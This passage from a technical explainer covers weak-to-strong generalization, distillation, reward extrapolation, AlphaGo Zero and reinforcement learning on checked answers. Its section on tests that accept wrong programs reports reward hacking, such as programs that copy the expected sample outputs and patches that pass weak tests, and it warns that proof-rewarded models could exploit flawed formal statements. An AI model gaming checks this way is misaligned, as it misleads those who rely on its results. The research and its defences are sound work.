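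With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher, this raised the PGR from 0.45 to 0.71 on another set of science questions, and from 0.18 to 0.41 and from 0.21 to 0.45 on two sets of reading questions. But part of the improvement may come from the extra training on ARC. When Lang and colleagues kept that training but didn't use the resulting estimates to choose labels, the PGR still rose to 0.64 on the science questions and to 0.33 and 0.30 on the reading questions.

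With a much weaker teacher, GPT-2, selective training raised the PGR by less on all three sets. On one of the reading sets, the PGR rose only from 0.04 to 0.15, and the confidence method of Burns and colleagues made the student less accurate than its teacher, with a PGR of −0.11. Estimates learned from ARC were no better than chance at separating the school mathematics problems the student could answer from those it couldn't.

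### Learning to predict the teacher's mistakes

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the rate at which student models agreed with their teachers was often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy. The two would have been equal if the students had learned only the truth, so the students must have copied some of their teachers' mistakes.

When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, but finding that moment requires true labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of this gain.

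Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though larger models can represent more functions. Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large pretrained model to learn from limited data. This may not hold for human teachers, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

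To test an extreme case, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" added the teacher's opinion to the end of every question, so the student could match the label just by reading it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method. Real students would have to work out the teacher's opinion, so the effect should be smaller, but the experiment shows that a student can lose almost all of its advantage when imitation is easy.

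How much a student improves on its labels also depends on the kind of errors they contain. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the student two sets of labels with the same error rate. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on labels from a teacher whose function it could represent exactly. The formulas for linear students predict this difference.

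A student can also pick up a teacher's limits outside the task it is learning. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a possible case, in which a student was trained on mathematics to match a small expert model. The student's score on difficult science questions rose from 38.9% to 54.4%, passing the expert's 51.8%. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 26.3% to 25.9%, close to the expert's 26.0%. The drop is consistent with the student absorbing the expert's weaknesses, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

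### Blind spots in common

A student can correct its teacher only where it knows something the teacher doesn't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models give the same answer than would be expected from their accuracies alone. They paired four small language models as teachers with three larger ones as students on 15 tasks. The more alike teacher and student were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, but after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was −0.35, still clearly different from zero.

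On average, the students were 75.1% accurate before training and the teachers 79.2%. Training on weak labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%, and training on true labels raised it to 86.3%. Goel and colleagues also examined the test questions on which the teacher and the student trained on true labels disagreed. The student trained on weak labels correctly answered 72% of those the teacher got wrong, which can only have come from its own knowledge. It also correctly answered 42% of those the teacher got right, so it learned things from the teacher that the other student had not learned from true labels.

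A student could therefore exceed the ceiling in the PGR formula. A student that combined everything the two models got right would have reached about 89%. Both models were wrong on the remaining 11% of questions.

Shared mistakes also undermine label correction. In the earlier example, suppose B is better, but the student gives A an 80% chance and the teacher also picks A. With the first set of error rates, the corrected probability for A rises to 0.56/0.64, or about 88%. Because the method counts their agreement as evidence for A, the student becomes more confident in the mistake.

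This problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that mistakes were more alike among more capable models, even those from different developers. People's mistakes may differ more from a model's, but these experiments used only AI teachers.

### Answers already seen in pretraining

Many of the language tasks resemble material on the internet. Burns and colleagues consider it highly likely that their models' training data included simple science questions like those in the tests, which would make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. Eliciting a future model's most valuable knowledge may be harder, because it might be something no person has written down.

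The AlexNet experiment partly answers this objection. The students' networks had learned from images alone, without labels for any classification task, yet the PGRs were 0.58 and 0.42. A student can therefore improve on its teacher without having seen correct labels. But different kinds of object look different, so a network can learn to distinguish them without labels. It is less clear that a model would form an equally distinct representation of, say, whether a long computer program is safe to run.

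### Knowing whether it worked

Calculating PGR in these experiments requires true labels, both to train the ceiling model and to test all three models. Nobody could calculate it in the situation the experiments are meant to represent, where nobody can reliably judge the student's answers. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, no procedure without true labels is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling whether a student has improved on its teacher, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

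Developers can choose a method on tasks where they have true labels, but it may fail on tasks where they don't. The agents' second-best method did well on chat and mathematics but harmed performance on code, and only the true labels for code revealed this.

Training on weak labels can also help when some true labels are available for the task. On a selection of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 72% by fitting only an output layer to true labels. Accuracy rose to 78% when they trained the whole model on weak labels before fitting the output layer to true ones. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the model's internal features, even though many of those labels were wrong.

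## Distilled language models that pass their teachers

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the student learned from one label per question. A language model can supply far more detailed labels, because at every point in a text it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Distillation means training a student on such outputs. Developers mostly use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, so the student is usually less capable than its teacher, but some students surpass their teachers.

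In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes texts and the student learns to predict them token by token. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on those instead. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 25%. Each text the teacher writes contains only one answer, while the probabilities show both at once. Over many texts, the answers appear in proportion to their probabilities, so either way the student learns to answer "Sydney" a quarter of the time.

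### Teacher probabilities compared with real text

The alternative to distillation is ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict real text. That text is the measured outcome here, because it records which token the writer chose. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on English web text, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on between a few billion and 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities. The score was cross-entropy on real text, where lower is better.

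They used these runs to fit a formula that predicts a student's cross-entropy to within about 1%. Its only inputs are the student's size, the number of tokens the student trains on and the teacher's cross-entropy. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy.

Distillation worked better when the student had a modest number of tokens to learn from, and ordinary training worked better when the student had plenty of tokens or computation. The crossover resembles the one in the offset example, because each passage of real text contains only one of the possible continuations, which makes it noisy, while the teacher's probabilities are less noisy but systematically wrong. With unlimited real text, a student reaches the best cross-entropy its size allows. According to the formula, a distilled student reaches that level only if its teacher is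 chosen optimally.

Distillation can save computation when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training gives a better student for the same total computation.

A smaller student can also benefit from a worse teacher. A student with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher tested than on the same amount of real text. A student with 1.82 billion parameters did better only with teachers from the group with the largest training budget. Beyond some point, though, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer match the teacher's probabilities closely.

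In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, a student larger than its teacher could reach a lower cross-entropy than the teacher, but only with a limited number of tokens. With more tokens, the student's cross-entropy rose again until it matched the teacher's. With enough labels, the student becomes a copy of its teacher, as in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear models. The evidence for the temporary lead comes from individual training runs, because the fitted formula adds a positive amount to the teacher's cross-entropy and so can't describe a student that does better than its teacher. The runs don't show why the student gets ahead, but it may learn the regularities of the language before it learns the teacher's particular mistakes.

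Labels that leave out part of the teacher's output can introduce an error that the teacher doesn't have. When Busbridge and colleagues trained small students only on the teacher's most likely token, the students became overconfident, and training on more tokens made this worse. In the example above, such a student would learn to give "Canberra" a probability near 100%, although the teacher gave it only 70%.

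### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023, many developers tried to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that these models did well in human evaluations because they had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident and well-organised style, but that their answers were often wrong. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers brought the style closer to ChatGPT's, but models trained on a broad range of its answers did no better on a test of factual questions, and some did worse.

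The human raters in this case were an unreliable check because they rewarded the part of the teacher's behaviour that was easiest to copy. The failure on factual questions is also unsurprising, since a few thousand answers about some subjects contain little information about others. A student that never learned a fact can only copy the teacher's tone in stating it.

Later work showed that a student can learn more than style from a teacher's texts, at least in mathematics. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on solutions written by a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student's average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 15.4% to 35.1%. The solutions contained worked reasoning, which a student can reuse on new problems, whereas a fact about one topic seldom helps with another. A 1.7-billion-parameter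 student improved much less, from 8.8% to 13.5%, and both students stayed far below the teacher's 59.7%.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

A student trained on its teacher's texts learns only from situations the teacher gets into. When the student writes by itself, it makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data.

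On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training texts. For every token, the teacher gives the probability that it would have written that token at that point. The token's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student gave a token 50%, the score is about +0.5 when the teacher gives it 80% and about −1.6 when the teacher gives it 10%.

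In Yang and colleagues' comparison, on-policy distillation raised the 4-billion-parameter student to 42.6% and the smaller one to 23.1%. But the method is still imitation, because the student reaches the highest possible average score, zero, by giving every token the same probability as the teacher does.

### Continuing in the teacher's direction

Yang and colleagues changed the objective so that the best student is no longer a copy. Their method, reward extrapolation, uses a third model called the reference, which is usually the model from which the teacher was made. Let S, T and R be the probabilities that the student, teacher and reference give to a whole answer. Ordinary on-policy distillation maximises the average of log(T/S) over the student's answers. Since log(T/S) = log(T/R) − log(S/R), this is the same as maximising

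average of log(T/R) − average of log(S/R)

The log-ratio log(T/R) acts as an implicit reward. It is positive for answers that became more likely when the reference was turned into the teacher. The average of log(S/R) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the student from the reference, and it penalises the student for moving away. Reward extrapolation multiplies the reward by a scaling factor λ:

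λ × average of log(T/R) − average of log(S/R)

The student that maximises this has

log S = log T + (λ − 1) × log(T/R) + a constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 1, the extra term disappears and the student imitates the teacher. Below 1, the student ends up between the reference and the teacher. Above 1, it goes past the teacher in the direction that led from the reference to the teacher.

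Suppose a question has two possible answers, and further training raised the probability of the right one from 10% in the reference to 30% in the teacher. At λ = 1.25, the best student gives the right answer 38% of the time, and at λ = 1.5, 46%. Sampling from the teacher at a low temperature, which helped the chess models, would make the right answer less likely, because it favours the most common answer and the teacher still gives the wrong one 70% of the time. Extrapolation instead favours whichever answer became more common during the further training. If that training had raised a wrong answer from 10% to 30%, extrapolation at λ = 1.25 would raise it to 38%.

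To test the method, Yang and colleagues made two specialist teachers from the same 4-billion-parameter model. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely. A mathematics answer earned a reward if its final result was correct, and a program if it passed all its unit tests. They then distilled each teacher back into the original model. These are average accuracies on four sets of mathematics problems and three of programming tasks:

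| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Specialist teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student at λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student at λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

A single student trained with both teachers at λ = 1.25 also beat each specialist in its own field, scoring 47.7% and 62.0%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. The margins at 1.25 are small, and they may be slightly overstated because Yang and colleagues chose that value after comparing accuracies on the same benchmarks.

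The student's gain over its teacher depended on measured outcomes as well as imitation, even though the student itself received no rewards for correct answers. When the original model was trained to become the teacher, checked answers and unit tests determined which responses became more likely. The student's training continued the same change a little further.

Training the teacher longer on outcomes eventually raised accuracy more than extrapolation did, but it took far more steps. After 100 more steps of reinforcement learning, the mathematics teacher reached only 46.9% accuracy, less than the student reached after 50 steps of extrapolation. A teacher trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500 reached 51.9%, well above that student. Extrapolating from this stronger teacher added only 0.3 points in mathematics, but extrapolating from a longer-trained teacher in code added 1.2 points.

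*RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) provides more direct evidence that outcomes matter. Its method, which needs no separate teacher, alternates between training a model on checked answers and distilling it towards an extrapolation of its own recent changes. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 62.7% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 60.0% when trained on outcomes alone. When the method extrapolated only from changes made by distillation, without checked answers, training collapsed within 60 steps. Accuracy on one set of problems fell to 2.4%, and the answers grew until they reached the length limit.

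Even when training on outcomes sets the direction of a model's parameter changes, moving further in that direction helps only up to a point. In a separate test, researchers took a smaller model at different stages of this training and extended the total change in its parameters. After 50 steps, doubling the change raised the score on a set of competition problems by 7.3 points. After 100 steps, doubling it lowered the score by 15 points, and after 200 steps, extending it by half lowered the score by 7.7 points.

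### When extrapolation fails

The results at λ = 1.25 have not held up everywhere. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, tried reward extrapolation on four models, each with a teacher made from it by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also tested their own version, which extrapolates the model's internal activity at every layer instead of its output probabilities. The figures are average accuracies in percent on competition problems:

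| Original model | Before training | Teacher | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

Extrapolating the output probabilities left every student below its teacher. On the three models that reinforcement learning had changed least, the student was no better than before distillation, and on Qwen3-4B it was 14 points worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise. The method estimates the log-ratio from one sampled token at a time, and extrapolation amplifies the noise in that estimate even if the log-ratio contains little useful signal. Amplified noise can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary on-policy distillation at λ = 1 also made those three models worse.

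The paper's version came out slightly ahead of all four teachers, but three of the four margins were within the variation between training runs. A further test on R1-Distill-1.5B checked whether the direction of extrapolation mattered. Moving the targets the same distance in a random direction gave 55.0%, compared with 56.4% for the direction set by reinforcement learning and 54.5% for no extrapolation.

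The teacher's scores can also be wrong before extrapolation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe a problem which states that 3⁴⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. The student began to write that 400 is the smallest positive exponent with this property, but the smallest is 100. The teacher gave the first digit, "4", a probability of 60%, compared with the student's 52%, so the teacher's score rewarded the mistake.

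They then compared a valid and an invalid next step at 200 points in students' solutions. The teacher preferred the invalid step at 27% of all points, but at 82% of the 60 points where the student's own next step had been wrong. The student's text had led the teacher into the same error. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) also attributes a failure of on-policy distillation to scoring the student's own tokens, and notes that training on checked answers usually scores the final outcome instead.

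Luo and colleagues responded by changing the target. They show the teacher the problem once in full and once with an important condition hidden, then extrapolate from the probabilities without the condition through those with it. In the example, hiding the condition raised the teacher's probability for "4" to 90% and lowered it for "1" from 31% to 1%. Because the correct digit, "1", depended more on the condition, the new target favoured it by 49% to 44%. Across the 200 cases, the adjustment cut the preference for invalid steps from 27% to 16%. Students trained this way gained 1.6 to 2.0 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The direction of the extrapolation comes from the wording of the problem, so the method can help with errors that arise from ignoring a condition, but only if the teacher can already use that condition.

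A teacher can also misjudge whole answers. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that one Qwen3-4B teacher gave higher scores to overlong, repetitive answers, and its student learned to produce them. With a different teacher, whose scores favoured correct and shorter answers, the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points.

Extrapolation can make such errors worse by inflating rare tokens. Suppose the teacher gives an unhelpful token a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the reference gives it 1 in 100,000. At λ = 1.5, the target probability is about 1 in 100. A ratio of 100 between two such small probabilities may mean very little, but the model has many chances to write the token in an answer thousands of tokens long. If the token prolongs or repeats the reasoning, this could help explain why answers tend to grow longer under extrapolation. *REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues,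 2026) also attributes instability to applying one λ to every token, and instead adjusts the strength for each token and batch.

Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D2-OPD*, limit the damage by capping how far the target may move from the teacher's probabilities at each position. They tested this on three pairs of Qwen3 models, each with a teacher larger than its student. In one pair, the 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 77.8% on competition problems. Its 4-billion-parameter student scored 27.6% with ordinary on-policy distillation, 32.1% with reward extrapolation and 47.2% with D2-OPD. The D2-OPD score fell to 43.3% without the cap and to 34.2% without the extrapolation. They trained each version only once, but the gaps between versions are large. All the students remained far below their teachers.

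The choice of reference matters too. For one teacher-student pair, Fang and colleagues had no copy of the teacher from before its final training, so they used the student as it was before distillation as the reference. The log-ratio reflected every difference between a large model and a small one, not just what the teacher's final training had changed. Reward extrapolation scored 33.8%, below the 38.9% of ordinary on-policy distillation. Yang and colleagues had gained 2 to 3 points with the same teacher and the same kind of reference, but their students had already been trained to follow instructions, while Fang and colleagues' student had only been pretrained.

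With the cap, the student in this pair reached 46.3%. Fang and colleagues had set the cap based on how often it took effect during training, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. When they later compared several caps on the test problems, the loosest one did best, at 48.5%.

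## Training on checked results in games, mathematics and code

Where reward extrapolation worked, it followed a direction that came from training on checked answers. A model can also train on checked results directly, without copying anyone's answers. Its accuracy is then limited by errors in the check and by its ability to find answers that pass, rather than by a teacher's mistakes.

### Learning Go from the results of games

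AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go from the rules and its own games, starting with random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats three steps:

1. Search. The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that have done well so far, and moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. It stops at a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one.
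2. Result. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
3. Update. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate of the winner towards the actual winner. The next games use the improved network.

Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and uses 960 of the 1,600 simulations on it. The network's new training target for that move is 60%, so the next search starts from a better estimate.

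The network therefore imitates a teacher, its own search, which improves whenever the network does. Game results correct errors that the search and the network share. If the network wrongly rated a kind of position as winning, the search would steer towards it and the network would learn those moves. The program would then lose games from such positions, and training on the losses would lower the rating.

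For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. They tested the networks on games between professionals:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, trained by self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

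The network trained on human games matched human players more closely, but the self-play networks predicted the winner more accurately. Within 24 hours of training, the self-play program also outplayed a similar program built on the human-trained network. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The human games came from amateurs, so games between stronger players might have produced a stronger imitator. But the larger version of AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning method but started from human games and used hand-designed inputs, so the match doesn't show how much the human games mattered.

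Even after training, much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the larger version was rated 5,185 with search. Its network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055.

### Rewarding correct answers

Mathematics and programming also allow automatic checks, such as the answer checks and unit tests that Yang and colleagues used to train their specialist teachers. Training language models on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

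The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on checked results. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer and more often included checking and alternative approaches. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

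The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer a weight:

weight = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model gives 8 answers, of which 2 are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these weights.

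If a share p of the answers is correct, the weights are √((1−p)/p) for correct answers and −√(p/(1−p)) for wrong ones. A correct answer therefore gets more weight when fewer answers are correct: +2.65 if it is the only one among eight, but +0.38 if it is one of seven. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

The improvement comes from the check, which adds information that the answers don't contain. A model trained to imitate all eight answers equally would still be right about 25% of the time. Voting wouldn't help either if the six wrong answers agreed, as in the chess trap example. The check picks out the two correct answers even when they are outnumbered, and nobody has to show the model how to reach them.

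Each check provides less information than the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, which is one reason such training needs so many attempts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1−p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts.

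Suppose that before this training, a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 6% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, the share of training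 problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's abilities set the limit for this kind of training. Distillation from a stronger teacher did not have this limit in their tests, and the distilled model beat its base model however many attempts both were allowed. A teacher can show the student a solution it would never have produced itself, whereas a check can only select among the student's own attempts.

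Later papers report similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

One reply is that pass@k credits base models for lucky answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also prove that rewarding final answers favours sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound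 reasoning does. For example, if half of a model's attempts are sound, and sound attempts are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, then training gives sound attempts an average weight of +0.61 and unsound ones −0.61.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is very unlikely. Wen and colleagues relied mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They checked its reliability by hand, but it can still make mistakes.

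A second reply is that losses on some problems hide gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem solved once in 8 attempts is almost certain to be solved within 256. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still makes the model produce fewer kinds of solution. In the paper's experiments, GRPO raised pass@1 on one set of mathematics problems from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%.

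Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave each wrong answer a fixed reward of −1 instead of comparing it with the other attempts at the same problem, so the model could still learn to avoid wrong answers when every attempt failed.

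Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of the problems counted as newly solvable.

The strongest evidence of new ability comes from puzzles that a base model had almost no chance of solving. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2010 computer game about sorting robots into a programming task with a newly invented syntax. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of the test puzzles after training.

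Rewarding only complete solutions had failed because the model never produced one, so Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. With partial credit alone, the share of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%, but this was enough for them to switch to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. In other tasks, the trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar elements but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

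Other experiments also suggest that the outcome depends on what the model can do before training:

- *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that adding easier problems enabled a model to learn a task on which it had never produced a correct answer.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. If the model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1.
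- In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could solve single algebra problems but not chains of them. Reinforcement learning taught it chains of three to five problems only if it had already seen examples with two.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer to this dispute depends on what the model can already do. If it occasionally produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but never combines them successfully, reinforcement learning can teach the combination only once some attempts succeed. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with small models, some models that reliably performed every separate step still failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning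 effective.

This also helps explain why AlphaGo Zero could start from random play. Every game of Go has a winner, so even very weak play gives the program some results to learn from. GRPO gives a language model nothing to learn from when all eight of its attempts at a hard mathematics problem are wrong.

Greater reliability is still a gain in accuracy, because a base model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt was right.

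### Tests that accept wrong programs

A check can be wrong. Unit tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program can pass all of them and fail on other inputs. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, counts an AI system's patch (a proposed change to the code) as correct if it passes the project's tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch for the web framework Django that produced the right text where the tests checked it but left out a necessary change to code that later processes web addresses, which no test covered.

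Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for these tasks, and the new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automated auditor looked for tests that each patch would fail and the developers' own fix would pass, and found such a test for 26.8% of the passing patches.

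Part of the variation comes from how hard each group looked for errors, but stricter tests can also reject correct programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the first version of SWE-ABS added tests tied to details of the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. Its developers revised or removed those tests before counting the rejected patches.

Wrong answers that pass the check matter more in training than in testing, because training makes whatever passes more common. Suppose one of the six wrong answers in the earlier group of eight is a program that the tests accept. Three answers now earn a reward, and the wrong one gets the same weight of +1.29 as the two correct ones. The tests will accept the same program every time, so the error is systematic and more attempts don't average it out. Earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

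*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured the effect of weak tests by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same programming tasks with either the original tests or a much larger set. With the original tests, wrong programs that earned rewards were concentrated on tasks where an inspection before training had found weak tests, with a share about 44 percentage points higher than on tasks with sound tests. But on new tasks, scored with the stricter tests, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points. The weak tests inflated the training scores but did little damage to the model's ability. A larger model, or a model trained for longer, might exploit them more.

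Some reward hacking is easy to recognise. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 programs written by a model trained in this way. Sixty contained shortcuts, mostly by copying the expected outputs of the sample cases into the program. Hidden tests caught 59 of them, and the other also contained a correct general solution.

Developers can reduce the number of wrong programs that pass by adding tests before training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), this cut the average share of wrong programs accepted from 8.27% to 2.11% on 257 problems, though the new tests also rejected some programs previously counted as correct. DeepSeek used fixed rules to compute R1-Zero's rewards because it had found that neural reward models, such as those trained on human ratings, were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

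### What a proof checker verifies

A proof can cover all of a program's inputs, while tests cover only some of them. SWE-Proof also had AI agents write a specification of what their patch should do. The audit lowered the pass rate by 27.0 points when the specification was in structured but informal language, and by only 0.1 points when it was formal, so that a computer could check a proof that the program met it.

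Mathematicians use proof checkers such as Lean in the same way. Once a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, Lean verifies that every step follows from the axioms and results already proved, whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean.

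Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published work made a narrower claim than the announcement. A mistake in a formal statement can also make it trivially true. For example, if the statement accidentally covers only natural numbers below zero, Lean will accept a proof that they have any property, because there are no such numbers. A model rewarded for proofs could learn to exploit such mistakes instead of learning mathematics.

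Lean also accepts axioms without proof. *p-neq-np-lean*, a public project, describes itself as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. But it adds two axioms, which it describes as classical results with published proofs. Lean verifies what follows from these axioms but does not check whether they are true. Another Lean project, *P vs NP* (2026), states that its conclusion depends on an unproved premise.

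A proof checker also does not test whether a result is important or original. In August 2026, OpenAI published machine-checked solutions to ten open mathematics problems. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in the proofs, which did not cite them.

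## Simulators learned from calculations and corrected with measurements

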